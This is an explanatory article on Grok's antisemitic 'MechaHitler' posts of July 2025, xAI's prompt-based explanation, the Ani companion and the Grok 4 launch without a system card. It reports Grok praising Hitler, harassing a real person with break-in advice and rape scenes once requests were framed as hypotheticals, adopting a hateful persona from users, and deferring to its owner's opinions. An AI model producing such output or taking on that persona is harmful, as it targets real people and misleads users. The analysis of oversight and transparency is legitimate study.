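# The Hard Fork podcast on Grok's "MechaHitler" posts of July 2025

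## The podcast, the chatbot and Grok's earlier failures

*X Hits Grok Bottom + More A.I. Talent Wars + ‘Crypto Week’* is a 68-minute episode of *Hard Fork*, the weekly technology podcast of The New York Times. The episode came out on 18 July 2025, and its first segment covers a bad two weeks at xAI, Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company, whose chatbot Grok had posted antisemitic messages on the social network X and called itself "MechaHitler". The other segments cover a fight over the start-up Windsurf and cryptocurrency bills in Congress. The xAI story merited coverage on a show for a general audience because Grok had failed publicly on X, X's chief executive Linda Yaccarino had just left, and Ani, a new animated companion in the Grok app, was engaging in sexually explicit role-play.

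### The hosts

Kevin Roose and Casey Newton launched *Hard Fork* in October 2022. Roose had been a columnist at The New York Times since 2017 (Roush, 2026, *Tech columnist Roose departing NY Times*). In February 2023 he published a long conversation with Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, whose replies included declarations of love and advice to leave his wife. Newton was Silicon Valley editor of The Verge before he founded Platformer, a newsletter about technology and democracy, in October 2020. He says more than 200,000 people read it each week.

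The timing of the launch helped the show. Roose says in *Leaving The Times* that Musk bought Twitter (now X) a few weeks after the first episode, and that ChatGPT came out a few weeks after that. Newton was breaking stories about Twitter, Roose had sources in the AI industry, and before long they covered almost nothing except AI. Newton in particular had covered Musk before. Gizmodo credits Platformer with reporting in 2023 that Musk flew to San Francisco and demanded changes to the ranking algorithm, annoyed that a Super Bowl post by President Biden had drawn 29 million views while his own had drawn 9 million. Users then saw a flood of Musk's posts.

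Both hosts have interests that a listener should know about. Newton's partner works at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude and competes with xAI. Newton discloses this near the top of his May 2025 Platformer column, *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, which also presents an Anthropic experiment as a more controlled way to steer a chatbot. The Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft at the end of 2023 over the use of its articles in training, and Newton wrote about the case in "OpenAI's news blues". These interests wouldn't obviously bias the hosts in the same direction. A sceptical listener could discount what Newton says about xAI because a rival employs his partner, but the lawsuit is against another of xAI's rivals, and if it biases anybody it should make them harder on OpenAI than on Musk.

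*Hard Fork* no longer exists in this form. On 18 June 2026, Roose announced that he would leave the Times in August, after a last episode, to start a company with Newton. Flynn and Fischer report in *Kevin Roose and Casey Newton partner with NPR* (2026) that Roose and Newton own the company, Machine Gods Media, equally and that Platformer remains a separate business. The hosts' new twice-weekly AI show, made in partnership with the public broadcaster NPR, started in October (*Casey Newton and Kevin Roose Launch 'Machine Gods' AI Podcast With NPR*, 2026).

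### How Grok answers on X

xAI (which merged with SpaceX in 2026 and has since changed its name) released Grok in November 2023. Musk pitched it as "maximally truth-seeking", in contrast to rival chatbots whose output he called "woke". X users can talk to Grok privately, much as they would use ChatGPT. The July messages came out of a different channel, the @grok reply bot: a user writes "@grok" in a post, usually with a question, and the answer appears in the thread for anyone to read. heise's *Grok can now also be marked in posts on X* described this as a new option in March 2025, so the bot was about two months old when it first went badly wrong in May.

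People took to it quickly. In *Grok in the Wild*, Mei, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) counted more than 7.1 million posts calling on the bot in the last week of August 2025. They also collected 41,735 English-language exchanges between August and November. About half were requests for information and 21.7% were requests for a fact-check. Fact-check requests were more common deep in a thread, where people are presumably already arguing. One of the roles they describe is "truth arbiter", where two users disagree and one of them asks Grok to settle it. The bot answers about 62% of the posts that call on it, and half of its answers have 20 views or fewer after 48 hours. So a bad reply usually does little harm unless somebody screenshots it or the same fault appears in thousands of replies at once.

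When a user tags Grok, it produces a reply in roughly the following way. Software at xAI starts with a system prompt, a block of standing instructions that the company writes and users normally don't see. It adds the user's post and earlier posts in the thread. According to X's help page, Grok can decide whether to search public X posts and the web, and the software adds any results. The language model, the trained network that produces the text, receives all this as one long document. It computes which word or fragment of a word is likely to come next, adds one, and repeats until the reply is complete. The software then posts the reply. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a catalogue entry for the prompt files that xAI has made public, describes them as templates, meaning, in programming, text with gaps that software fills in each time.

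The thread is part of the model's input, so a hateful post higher up can shape the reply. xAI gave this influence as one cause of the July messages, in an explanation that the software developer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced. The system prompt is also part of the input and stays the same from one reply to the next, so an edit to it can affect every reply.

An invented case shows how far one line can reach. Suppose a bot's system prompt tells it only to answer the user's question briefly and politely. One person asks why the leaves on their tomato plants have gone yellow, and the reply talks about watering and nitrogen. Another asks when the library closes and gets a time. Now somebody at the company adds a line: treat it as established that the town's tap water is unsafe, and mention this in every answer. Nobody has retrained the model, and the two questions are the same as before. But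 the tomato grower now reads that bottled water might be wiser, and the library's closing time comes with a warning about its drinking fountain. Delete the line and the warnings stop with the next reply. (A milder wording, "mention this where relevant", would probably leave the library alone and still spoil the tomatoes.)

Newton's column cites two computer scientists, interviewed by the news site 404 Media, who said that editing the system prompt is what you'd do if you wanted to change a bot's output very quickly and didn't care about the effect on everything else. Newton contrasts this with Golden Gate Claude, an Anthropic experiment that took far more work. Researchers first had to find the features inside the network that corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge and then amplify them. Claude then mentioned the bridge in love stories and in advice on how to spend ten dollars.

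### February 2025

xAI released the model Grok 3 on 17 February 2025 and had two embarrassments within a week. First, users shared screenshots in which Grok said that Musk and Donald Trump deserved the death penalty. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, called this a "really terrible and bad failure", and the company patched it. Then users noticed a line in Grok's system prompt telling it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation".

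This interference was harder to notice than the tap-water line because it removed evidence from the answer instead of adding something odd. A user who asked who spreads misinformation on X would get a reply that looked normal. Users caught it only because they could inspect Grok's prompt at the time.

In *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, Nolan (2025) reports Babuschkin's explanation that an employee made the change without asking anyone for confirmation. Babuschkin said the employee had come from OpenAI, which Musk co-founded and has feuded with for years, and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". He also said that Musk was not involved and that xAI reversed the change as soon as people pointed it out. "If you ask me, the system is working as it should," he wrote. Openness did work, in that outsiders found the line and the company removed it.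 But it is hard to say the system was working when, by his own account, a single employee could rewrite the instructions behind Grok's answers without anyone else checking.

Removing the line may not have restored the old behaviour, either. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) cites tests from April in which Grok no longer repeated its earlier criticism of Musk and Trump, although xAI maintained that the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspects other controls, such as further training of the model or adjustments to the probabilities of its outputs. That seems plausible but unproven, since an ordinary model update could have had the same effect.

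 When somebody asked xAI to be more open about such controls, Babuschkin replied "Good point".

### May 2025

The second failure came on Wednesday 14 May, when for several hours the reply bot answered questions on all sorts of subjects by talking about "white genocide" in South Africa. This is a far-right conspiracy theory that white South Africans, especially farmers, are being killed in an organised campaign. Musk, who grew up in South Africa, has repeatedly promoted it, and the country's government strongly denies it. The subject was in the news that week because the Trump administration had just brought a small group of white South Africans to the United States as refugees.

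Grok brought up South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about the streaming service Max going back to the name HBO and another about a baseball player's salary. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, tested it by posting a photo from a dog show with the question "is this true?" The reply began by calling the claim of white genocide "highly controversial". Golbeck told the Associated Press, whose report appeared in Newsday (2025), that somebody had evidently "hard-coded" the response. She reasoned that chatbot output normally varies, but these replies made nearly identical points whatever the question.

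*Grok’s Fixation on South Africa*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Grok gave the text of an instruction to accept the narrative as real and to reflect it in its answers "even if the query is unrelated". Such an instruction would explain the dog show example, but Grok's account is weak evidence because chatbots readily make up plausible accounts of their own workings, and xAI did not publish the altered prompt. Whatever the instruction said, it did not make Grok argue for the claim consistently. Fortune (2025) got a reply stating that "no credible evidence" supports the claim, so the edit seems to have controlled the topic of Grok's replies much better than their conclusions.

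xAI said nothing for nearly two days. Late on Thursday it announced that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the reply bot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on the Wednesday, directing Grok "to provide a specific response on a political topic", in breach of company policy. It did not name the person. Gizmodo guessed that Musk had demanded the change, as he had with the ranking algorithm in 2023, but it was only a guess.

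On 15 May, after the South African replies, Grok cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust, saying that numbers can be manipulated for political ends. The OECD's *Grok AI chatbot spreads false white genocide claims and Holocaust denial* (2025) logs both as one incident, and xAI blamed both on the same unauthorised change. The Decoder thought the Holocaust answer could have been a side effect of that change, if the unauthorised instruction had also told Grok to distrust mainstream narratives in general. But the prompt that xAI put online that Thursday told Grok to be "extremely skeptical" and not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media", so an approved instruction could also have pushed the answer in that direction.

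### What xAI promised

Along with its explanation, xAI announced three remedies:

1. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so that the public could review and comment on every change.
2. It would add checks to stop employees from modifying the prompt without review. A review process already existed in May, and Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes the company's admission that someone had "circumvented" it.
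3. It would set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock and respond to incidents "not caught by automated systems".

The first remedy, publishing Grok's system prompts, made formal policy of a principle xAI had already stated. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* (2025), reproduces a since-deleted post in which Babuschkin said the company deliberately left its prompts unprotected so that users could see what it was asking Grok to do. Publication helps only if the public file matches the one in use, though, and Willison noted in July that xAI was still updating the repository by hand.

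Review can stop an employee who acts alone, which is what xAI said had happened in both February and May, but it can't stop a bad line that the reviewers approve. The remaining safeguard was monitoring, where xAI had a poor record. People outside the company had spotted and publicised both failures before it gave any explanation. Newton welcomed the new monitoring team, "assuming xAI actually follows through". Grok's "MechaHitler" posts tested that monitoring on 8 July, less than eight weeks later.

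## What Grok posted in July 2025 and how xAI explained it

Musk had been complaining about Grok's politics for weeks before the July posts. In June, a user asked about political violence in the United States, and Grok answered that right-wing violence had been more frequent and deadlier since 2016. Musk called this a "major fail" on 17 June and wrote that Grok was "parroting legacy media". Four days later he asked X users for "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" statements that xAI could train on. The suggestions included claims that second-hand smoke isn't real and that Michelle Obama is a man, according to *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025).

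On Friday 4 July Musk announced that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly" and that users should notice a difference. He didn't say what had changed. Part of the answer appeared on GitHub on Sunday 6 July, when xAI uploaded a rewritten system prompt. Saeedy (2025), in *Why xAI's Grok Went Rogue*, a Wall Street Journal report, quotes the line that became famous: Grok "should not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", so long as they were "well substantiated". Another new line told it to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased. (Fortune (2025) puts the change on the Monday. Since xAI updated the public files by hand, an upload date doesn't settle when a line went live.)

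The new prompt changed Grok's political answers. When The New York Times asked Grok the question about political violence again, the reply now associated the left with more incidents. The Decoder reports that, in the Times's tests, xAI's updates had pushed Grok's answers to the right on more than half the questions by 11 July, though its answers still leaned left on abortion and discrimination.

### The posts of 8 July

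The first really bad replies seem to have been in Polish. *MechaHitler*, an 80,000 Hours video that reconstructs the day, contrasts a neutral reply about Polish politics from Monday with one from Tuesday morning in which Grok joined in obscene abuse of the politician Roman Giertych.

A few hours later Grok did the same in English. A troll account named "Cindy Steinberg", with a stolen photograph and a surname chosen to sound Jewish, had posted gleefully about children who died in that month's Texas floods. Replying to a screenshot, Grok identified the woman in it as Steinberg, called her a radical leftist and added, "and that surname? Every damn time, as they say", a stock phrase among antisemites. Grok explained the phrase when users asked what it meant. One user asked which 20th-century figure would deal best with "this problem", and Grok named Hitler. In another reply it approvingly described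 rounding people up and sending them to camps.

The woman in the screenshot had no connection to these events. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) traces what appears to be the same video to a 2021 TikTok post. Users told Grok it had the wrong person, and Grok admitted the error several times, but according to CBS News, it kept making antisemitic remarks, sometimes in the same conversation.

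Other people used Grok to target Will Stancil, a lawyer and Democrat in Minnesota who posts about urban planning and politics. It gave one of them advice on breaking into his house and estimated from his posting times when he would be asleep. It also wrote rape scenes about him. Stancil told Saeedy that there were "hundreds and hundreds" of such posts and that he was considering legal action. 80,000 Hours reports that Grok refused at first but complied once users presented the request as a hypothetical.

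"MechaHitler" is a version of Hitler from the video game *Wolfenstein 3D*. A user mentioned the name in a since-deleted thread, and Grok adopted it and used it repeatedly. Screenshots are a poor guide to how common such replies were, because people share the worst ones. Early in the day, Grok praised Hitler when baited, then called him a genocidal monster when somebody followed up.

xAI deleted many of the posts and stopped the bot's text replies on Tuesday afternoon. For a while it answered only with images, and then it stopped doing that too. The private version of Grok stayed available, as KEYT reports. Turkey blocked some of Grok's content after it insulted President Erdoğan, and Poland said it would report xAI to the European Commission (Maginative (2025) lists both reactions). The Anti-Defamation League, which had defended Musk earlier in the year when other Jewish groups didn't, called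 the posts "irresponsible, dangerous and antisemitic".

On the morning of Wednesday 9 July, Linda Yaccarino announced that she was stepping down as X's chief executive. She gave no reason. One of Grok's sexually explicit replies on Tuesday had been about her. There is no direct evidence that this was why she left, though many people concluded that it was.

### xAI's explanation

xAI apologised late on Friday 11 July, California time, in a thread from the Grok account that also set out a technical explanation. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces much of it. At about 11 PM Pacific time on Monday 7 July, the company said, it updated some code "upstream" of the @grok reply bot, which presumably means software that assembles the input before the language model receives it. The update brought back a block of deprecated instructions, old lines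 that xAI had retired, and added them to what the model read. Nobody had touched the model. The update stayed live for 16 hours.

To find out which of the old lines did the damage, xAI ran ablations. In an ablation, engineers take one part out of a system, run it again on the same input and see whether the fault goes away. xAI blamed three lines:

- "You tell it like it is", with the addition that "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
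- An order to "understand the tone, context and language of the post" and to answer in the same manner.
- "Reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging", followed by an order not to repeat information already in the post.

These instructions would probably be harmless in most threads, but they can make a bot hostile in an angry one. Suppose football fans are insulting a referee, and one of them tags a bot to ask whether a tackle was a foul. An ordinary chatbot explains the rule. A bot told to reflect the tone of the post answers as an angry fan would. If it must also sound human and be engaging, it is less likely to give a dry answer or refuse, since people in such a thread seldom do either. Because it can't repeat what was said, it has to add an insult of its own rather than just agree. The line about offending people removes a reason to hold back. The bot's reply then becomes part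 of the thread, so the next time someone tags it, it has a harsher tone to reflect.

The same reasoning applies if the users are neo-Nazis instead of football fans. xAI said the lines led Grok to "ignore its core values" for the sake of engagement and to reinforce any leanings users had already shown, "including any hate speech in the same X thread". xAI did not claim that the line about repetition forced Grok to escalate. That is an inference, but it follows from the wording.

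The timing can be checked against other accounts. In the table below, the times of the update and the shutdown come from xAI, and the start time of the Steinberg thread comes from 80,000 Hours. The times of the two posts in the last rows come from Czopek and were converted from Eastern time.

| Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 July, about 11 PM | The update goes live (8 AM on 8 July in Warsaw) |
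| 8 July, about 8 AM | The "Steinberg" thread begins |
| 8 July, "morning" | xAI notices bad replies and starts to investigate |
| 8 July, about 3 PM | Grok calls its earlier posts "an unacceptable error" |
| 8 July, 3:13 PM | xAI disables the bot |
| 8 July, about 4 PM | The Grok account says that xAI is removing posts |

Sixteen hours from 11 PM is 3 PM, so the stated duration matches the shutdown time. Even if "morning" means just before noon, xAI left the bot running for more than three hours after it knew something was wrong, and closer to seven if staff noticed when the Steinberg thread began to spread. xAI had promised round-the-clock monitoring in May. It said it disabled the bot because of "increased abusive usage", and according to 80,000 Hours it still didn't know about the restored instructions at that point.

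xAI also described its normal testing: it evaluates a new model alone, then tests the model together with the bot's system prompt against the kinds of people who use X. It didn't say why this failed to catch the problem. The likeliest reason is that nobody thought of a change to the surrounding code as something that needed those tests.

### Does the explanation hold up?

Some of the evidence supports xAI's explanation. The update went live at breakfast time in Poland, and Polish users saw the change that morning. On the Monday, the "politically incorrect" line was already published on GitHub, but Grok was still giving neutral answers to provocative questions about Polish politics. The private version of Grok doesn't seem to have malfunctioned in the same way, as you'd expect if the fault was in code used only by the public bot. So something probably changed late on Monday night, and xAI's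 update is a good candidate.

But Grok had been posting antisemitic material before the update. On Sunday 6 July a user asked whether a particular group ran Hollywood and injected subversive themes into films, and Grok answered "Yes" and pointed to Jewish executives. The Algemeiner's *Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot Promoted Antisemitic Conspiracy Trope After New Upgrade* covers the exchange, and MobileSyrup reproduces a post from 7 July in which Grok defended its claims about Hollywood. The question was leading, and the replies, which relied on what "critics" and "theories" supposedly held, were much milder than praise of Hitler. Still, in June, as eWeek notes, Grok had described claims of "Jewish control" as antisemitic. Its answer had therefore changed at least a day before the deprecated instructions came back. In its explanation, xAI doesn't address this change or describe the improvement of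 4 July.

The account of Grok as a mirror fits some of the 8 July posts well, such as the name "MechaHitler", which a user supplied, and the abuse of Stancil, which users asked for. It fits the Steinberg reply poorly, because the troll's post was hateful about white children but contained no antisemitism for Grok to copy beyond the bait of the surname. Grok made the remark about Jewish surnames itself. Engadget also reports Nazi references in replies to users who hadn't prompted them. Grok may have picked up the joke from other people in those threads, but this is hard to check because so many posts were deleted.

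What about the published line? Many people blamed it at first. Willison's *14 posts tagged “grok”*, a collection of his notes, includes his best guess from 10 July that the "politically incorrect" line and the one about media bias were at the root of the problem. xAI removed the former on the Tuesday night, which suggests that somebody there suspected it too. Two days after Willison's guess the company blamed different lines, and he added a correction. The neutral Polish answers from Monday are a reason to think that the published line wasn't enough to cause the worst posts. It may well have helped. For 16 hours the model was apparently reading both sets of instructions, one encouraging politically incorrect claims and the other telling it not to mind offending people. xAI hasn't published its ablations, so nobody outside can see whether it tried the old lines without the new one. (A version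 of the line was back in the prompt within days, with a stricter demand for evidence.)

xAI's claim that the fault was "independent of the underlying language model" is the hardest to accept as it stands, because three other statements from Musk and the company seem to conflict with it. In its first response, on the Tuesday evening, xAI mentioned updating the model "where training could be improved". On the Wednesday, Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". On 12 July, hours after the apology, he said he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem through the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". A foundation model is the language model produced by the first and largest stage of training, on huge amounts of text.

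The description of Grok as "too compliant" is easy enough to reconcile with the official account, because the restored lines told Grok to follow the people it was talking to. Musk's remark about garbage is harder to reconcile. He wanted a prompt that avoided both "MechaHitler" and what he considered woke answers, so he may have had left-wing text in mind as much as Nazi text. Even so, he was saying that instructions couldn't fix the behaviour because the cause lay in the model.

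Both statements can be true. The update can explain why Grok broke down on that Tuesday and not the week before, but it can't explain why three mild sentences were enough. Ian Bicking, a programmer whom Willison quotes, thought it "very credulous" to blame the prompt alone, since a tweak of this kind doesn't push other companies' models into Nazism. He added that if the prompt did unlock the behaviour, that was a sign of a looser approach to safety at xAI. Bicking reported no tests, and determined users do get other chatbots to produce vile things, but he is probably right that the prompt alone doesn't explain the posts. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that language models are first trained on unfiltered text from the internet, which for most of them includes plenty of Nazi propaganda. Developers then train them further not to produce it. A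 few sentences about tone evidently overrode that further training in Grok.

It is also unclear which model was running. Grok's replies that day referred to "Grok 3", but chatbots are unreliable about which model they are, and 80,000 Hours cites "decent evidence" that xAI had quietly switched to a newer reasoning model over the weekend. If so, old instructions alone seem an even less adequate explanation, because xAI would have been using them with a model it had little experience running in public.

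### X's users or xAI's instructions?

Charlie Warzel, who covers technology for The Atlantic, mainly blamed X. In an interview carried by GBH, he said that Grok could take in the whole platform in an instant and produce a "snapshot" of it, which turned out to be bigoted. He linked this to the white nationalists whose accounts Musk had reinstated. He also called the prompt's "politically incorrect" line "pretty anodyne" and argued that the people who write such prompts can't tell how a model will interpret them.

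The second argument is stronger than the first. If xAI's explanation is even roughly right, Grok was reflecting the threads in which people tagged it. On 8 July many of those people were trolls competing for the worst screenshot, so the threads were a very skewed sample of X. Still, X had many such users, and they found the weakness within hours, which does reveal something about the platform. Grok's live searches may have made things worse by turning up its own viral posts and feeding the persona back to it, but 80,000 Hours offers this only as a possibility.

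Nate Persily, a professor at Stanford Law School, asked whether the rants came from mass prodding by users or from instructions that were flawed all along. In The Washington Post's *X ordered its Grok chatbot to ‘tell like it is.’* (2025), he said that tricking a chatbot into saying terrible things is less interesting unless it shows how the model normally performs. By xAI's own account it was both, and the two can't really be separated, because the instructions told Grok to go along with users' prodding. xAI therefore has less reason to blame users than a company whose safeguards they broke through, since it had accidentally told the bot to take its cue from them.

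Persily also complained of "zero visibility" into how companies build these models to perform. This was slightly unfair to Grok, because xAI published more than most of its rivals. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) credits xAI with regularly releasing the full text of its system prompts, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta released none for their leading models. Outsiders could therefore see that xAI added the "politically incorrect" line on 6 July and removed it on 8 July, and compare these changes with screenshots of the posts.

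People reading the prompts that xAI published on GitHub couldn't see the lines it blamed. Willison searched the history of those prompts and did not find the line about offending people who are politically correct. The restored block did share some wording with the prompt that xAI uploaded in mid-May, including the instruction to be "extremely skeptical" of mainstream authority. The block may have been an older draft, retired before xAI began publishing its prompts, which would be an innocent explanation. Or xAI may have been using instructions that it never put on GitHub. Either way, the public files on 8 July did not show the instructions Grok was using. The code, the ablations and the evaluations that xAI says it runs before a release were also private, so outsiders mostly have to take its word for what happened. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's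 "horrific behavior"* calls the explanation a "flimsy excuse" and traces the posts to Musk's wish to build his politics into the model. The Hollywood replies give that view some support, but Musk could have wanted a right-wing chatbot without wanting one that behaved like this, and xAI did shut it off.

### Grok 4's surname and Musk's opinions

CBS News' *Musk unveils Grok 4 update* reports that Musk introduced Grok 4 in a livestream late on 9 July, the day after the posts. Users soon found two new faults unrelated to the deprecated instructions.

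Grok 4's habit of looking up Musk's views attracted attention first. Jeremy Howard, a data scientist, asked it whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians and demanded a one-word answer. A caption on the screen read "Considering Elon Musk's views". According to Gizmodo, Grok went through 29 of Musk's posts and 35 web pages, then answered "Israel". Willison (2025), in *Grok*, describes paying for an account and seeing the same kind of search on his first attempt. But The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that Grok did not search for Musk when asked about the best type of mango. It also reports that asking "who should one" support, instead of "who do you", got a longer answer with a range of sources.

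Nothing in the system prompt told Grok 4 to search for Musk's opinions. Willison's explanation was that the model "knows" xAI built it and that Musk owns xAI, so it searches for his opinion when asked for its own. xAI more or less confirmed this on 15 July, in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces. According to xAI, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, then searched for what the company or Musk had said to align itself with them.

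The other fault arose from the previous week's posts. Grok 4 has no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the internet. The most prominent result was the viral "MechaHitler" meme, and Grok gave that as its name. Deleting the posts of 8 July hadn't removed the screenshots, jokes and news stories about them, and a model that searches the web for facts about itself will find those.

xAI treated both faults with new lines in the prompt, although a comment it had added there two days earlier said that a fix to "the underlying model" was in the works. One line required answers to come from Grok's "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or "past Grok". Another told it not to trust outside sources about its own identity and to avoid searching X or the web in such cases, to which xAI later added "even when asked".

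## The episode of 18 July 2025 and the argument about safety practices

xAI had announced its fixes for Grok 4 three days before *Hard Fork* got to the story. The New York Times describes the xAI segment as a run through "many dramatic headlines", though apart from Musk these have little in common. Yaccarino left X without giving a reason, the antisemitic posts were an accident by xAI's account, and Ani is something the company built and launched on purpose.

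The description lists topics but not arguments. Without a transcript, the best guide to the hosts' views is their writing from those months, mostly Newton's columns for Platformer. He may have been kinder or harsher on air, and his columns can't show where Roose disagreed with him.

### Ani

Musk announced Grok's companions on 14 July, six days after the "MechaHitler" posts. The companions are animated characters who talk with the user inside the Grok app, at first only for paying subscribers, according to Engadget's *Grok's AI chatbot now includes companions for you to 'romance'*. One, Ani, is an anime goth girl in a short black dress and fishnet stockings. Another, Rudy, is a foul-mouthed red panda.

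Newton tried the chatbots for Platformer, and 9to5Mac's *Grok may be breaking App Store rules with sexualized AI chatbots* quotes what he found. In "Bad Rudy" mode, the panda insulted the user and then suggested they commit crimes together. Ani was "more than willing to describe virtual sex with the user", including bondage. Newton also quoted Ani's system instructions, which told the model to play the user's "CRAZY IN LOVE girlfriend", with "an extremely jealous personality", in a codependent relationship.

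Like the @grok reply bot, Ani depends on a system prompt, but its conversations are private and can go on for weeks. If a user mentions that he is having dinner with friends on Friday, an ordinary chatbot would tell him to enjoy himself. A model instructed to be jealous and possessive might ask who else will be there and why he would rather see them. Some people will enjoy this as fiction, but it could give a lonely person a reason to stay at home. That arguably makes the jealousy instruction more worrying than the sexual content.

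The sexual content was the more immediate problem for Apple, whose app rules forbid "overtly sexual or pornographic material". Its App Store rated Grok as suitable for ages 12 and up, with only "infrequent/mild" suggestive themes. The rating hadn't changed when Newton returned to the subject later that summer. The New York Times' *Elon Musk gambles on sexualised AI companions* reports that by October users had to enter a birth year that made them over 18. A child can type in any year, however. Common Sense Media, which reviews technology for families, later tested Grok using accounts posing as teenagers and still found companions offering erotic role-play.

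Alex Cardinell, founder of the companion company Nomi AI, made a case for such products to the Times. He said that many of Nomi's users are divorced or widowed, and that they can withdraw consent "extremely safely by just closing the app". But Cardinell has a commercial interest in companions, and closing the app is harder if the character has instructions to be possessive. 9to5Mac worried most about young people who get attached, and cited a 14-year-old who died by suicide after falling in love with a chatbot from another company, Character.AI. That case is weak evidence about Ani in particular, but it shows that xAI wasn't the first company to face the risk.

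A July column summary on Platformer warned that AI companions are "arriving faster than platforms can build guardrails around them". This seems too generous to xAI. Guardrails such as age checks did lag behind, but the possessiveness was in the instructions. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI #125* that xAI was also advertising for a "Waifu Engineer" (fans use "waifu" for a fictional woman they treat as a partner). He quotes Cate Hall, who asked why xAI was so focused on "creating waking nightmares of products".

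### Newton's argument about adversarial AI

In his May column for Platformer, Newton had treated Grok's "white genocide" replies as an early, clumsy case of an AI product working against the people who use it, which he expected to become common. Everybody noticed Grok's replies because they were so irrelevant, but he predicted that later interventions would be subtler and more personal.

Newton's examples go beyond Grok. A chatbot can flatter people to keep them talking so that they see more adverts. YouTube was testing AI that finds when a viewer is most absorbed in a video, so that it could show an advert then, and Netflix was testing adverts that look more like the programmes around them. A company can also change a chatbot without telling anyone, which Newton thought was the danger most relevant to Grok.

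He had good evidence that companies do this all the time. Drew Breunig, who reviewed the 17,000-word system prompt of Anthropic's Claude, found many "hotfixes", snippets added to correct problems after release. Anthropic used one to inform Claude that Trump was president, because the model's knowledge cutoff was October 2024. Google's May update to Gemini 2.5 Pro improved its coding, but some early testers found it worse at other tasks. Researchers also objected that companies were retiring old models without notice.

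Little of this is adversarial. The Trump hotfix made Claude more accurate (Newton calls it benign), and Google presumably didn't mean to annoy non-programmers. But in all these cases the user can't see the change. That is a problem even when the motive is innocent, because a hidden edit to fix a date looks the same from outside as one to protect the owner. Grok's February instruction to ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump is a better example for Newton's purposes than anything it did in May.

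Newton had concluded that chatbots "express what their creators tell them to", whatever values are in their training data. This fits Ani but not the "MechaHitler" posts, since nobody at xAI seems to have wanted them. Newton himself noted in his column that Grok often contradicted Musk on immigration and transgender issues. xAI could change Grok's behaviour with a sentence, but it couldn't reliably predict the effect. Grok 4's searches for Musk's opinions are stranger still, because the prompt contained no instruction to defer to him.

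Newton also quoted the writer Max Read, who thought Musk's meddling might backfire. Read argued that people may trust an AI that seems to work like magic, but once they know somebody is steering it, they can be as suspicious of it as of a newspaper or a cable channel. Techdirt's *Grok Becomes ‘MechaHitler,’ Twitter Becomes X* went further in July and argued that users should choose their own values, sources and filters instead of getting Musk's through a system prompt. One owner's edit would then no longer reach everyone at once. A neo-Nazi could still set up a private MechaHitler, but it wouldn't post from Grok's official account.

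### Politicians and chatbots

A state attorney general also wanted to steer chatbots that month. In Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump*, Newton wrote about Missouri's Andrew Bailey, who had just sent threatening letters to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta. Bailey complained that their chatbots had put Trump last when asked to rank the last five presidents on antisemitism. He called this deceptive to consumers and demanded internal documents about any suppression or down-ranking of sources.

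Newton thought the companies would win in court. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court had sided unanimously with the National Rifle Association against a New York regulator who pressured insurers to stop doing business with it. Genevieve Lakier, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told Newton that, by the same principle, Bailey may enforce consumer law but can't use the threat of it to change how a chatbot ranks Trump. Evelyn Douek of Stanford warned that a demand for documents can turn up embarrassing emails even if the case behind it is hopeless, and that a company may decide it's easier to appease the official than to fight. Newton thought most of the companies had already chosen to appease.

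Newton pointed out that Bailey hadn't written to xAI, whose chatbot was calling itself MechaHitler. "I wonder why," he added. His suspicion of favouritism is reasonable, but the missing letter was weak evidence for it because only days had passed since the posts. Grok's instruction about Trump in February is a better comparison. Bailey said he was looking for companies that obscure some of their inputs to produce "a deliberately curated response", and the instruction was much closer to that than a ranking he disliked.

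The next *Hard Fork* episode, on 25 July, seems to have continued this political discussion. Its reading list in The New York Times' podcast listing includes "Trump Plans to Give A.I. Developers a Free Hand" and "The Chatbot Culture Wars Are Here", and Read was among the guests. The headlines and guest list aren't enough to determine what anyone concluded about Grok or "woke AI".

### Grok 4 without a system card

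Safety researchers had a different complaint, that xAI had launched Grok 4 without a system card. Leading AI companies normally publish this report when they release a powerful new model. It describes the model's abilities and limits, the safety tests the company ran and the dangers it found. According to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, xAI hadn't published safety tests for earlier versions either.

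A system card matters most when the test results are bad. If tests show that a model can help someone make a biological weapon, the company may need extra safeguards before release, and outsiders will want to know whether it added them. Without a card, they can't tell whether the company found a danger, tested properly and found none, or didn't test. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, made roughly this point about xAI: "One wonders what evals [tests] they ran, whether they were done properly". He called the omission "reckless" and cited Grok 4's searches for Musk's views as an example of worrying behaviour that xAI hadn't documented.

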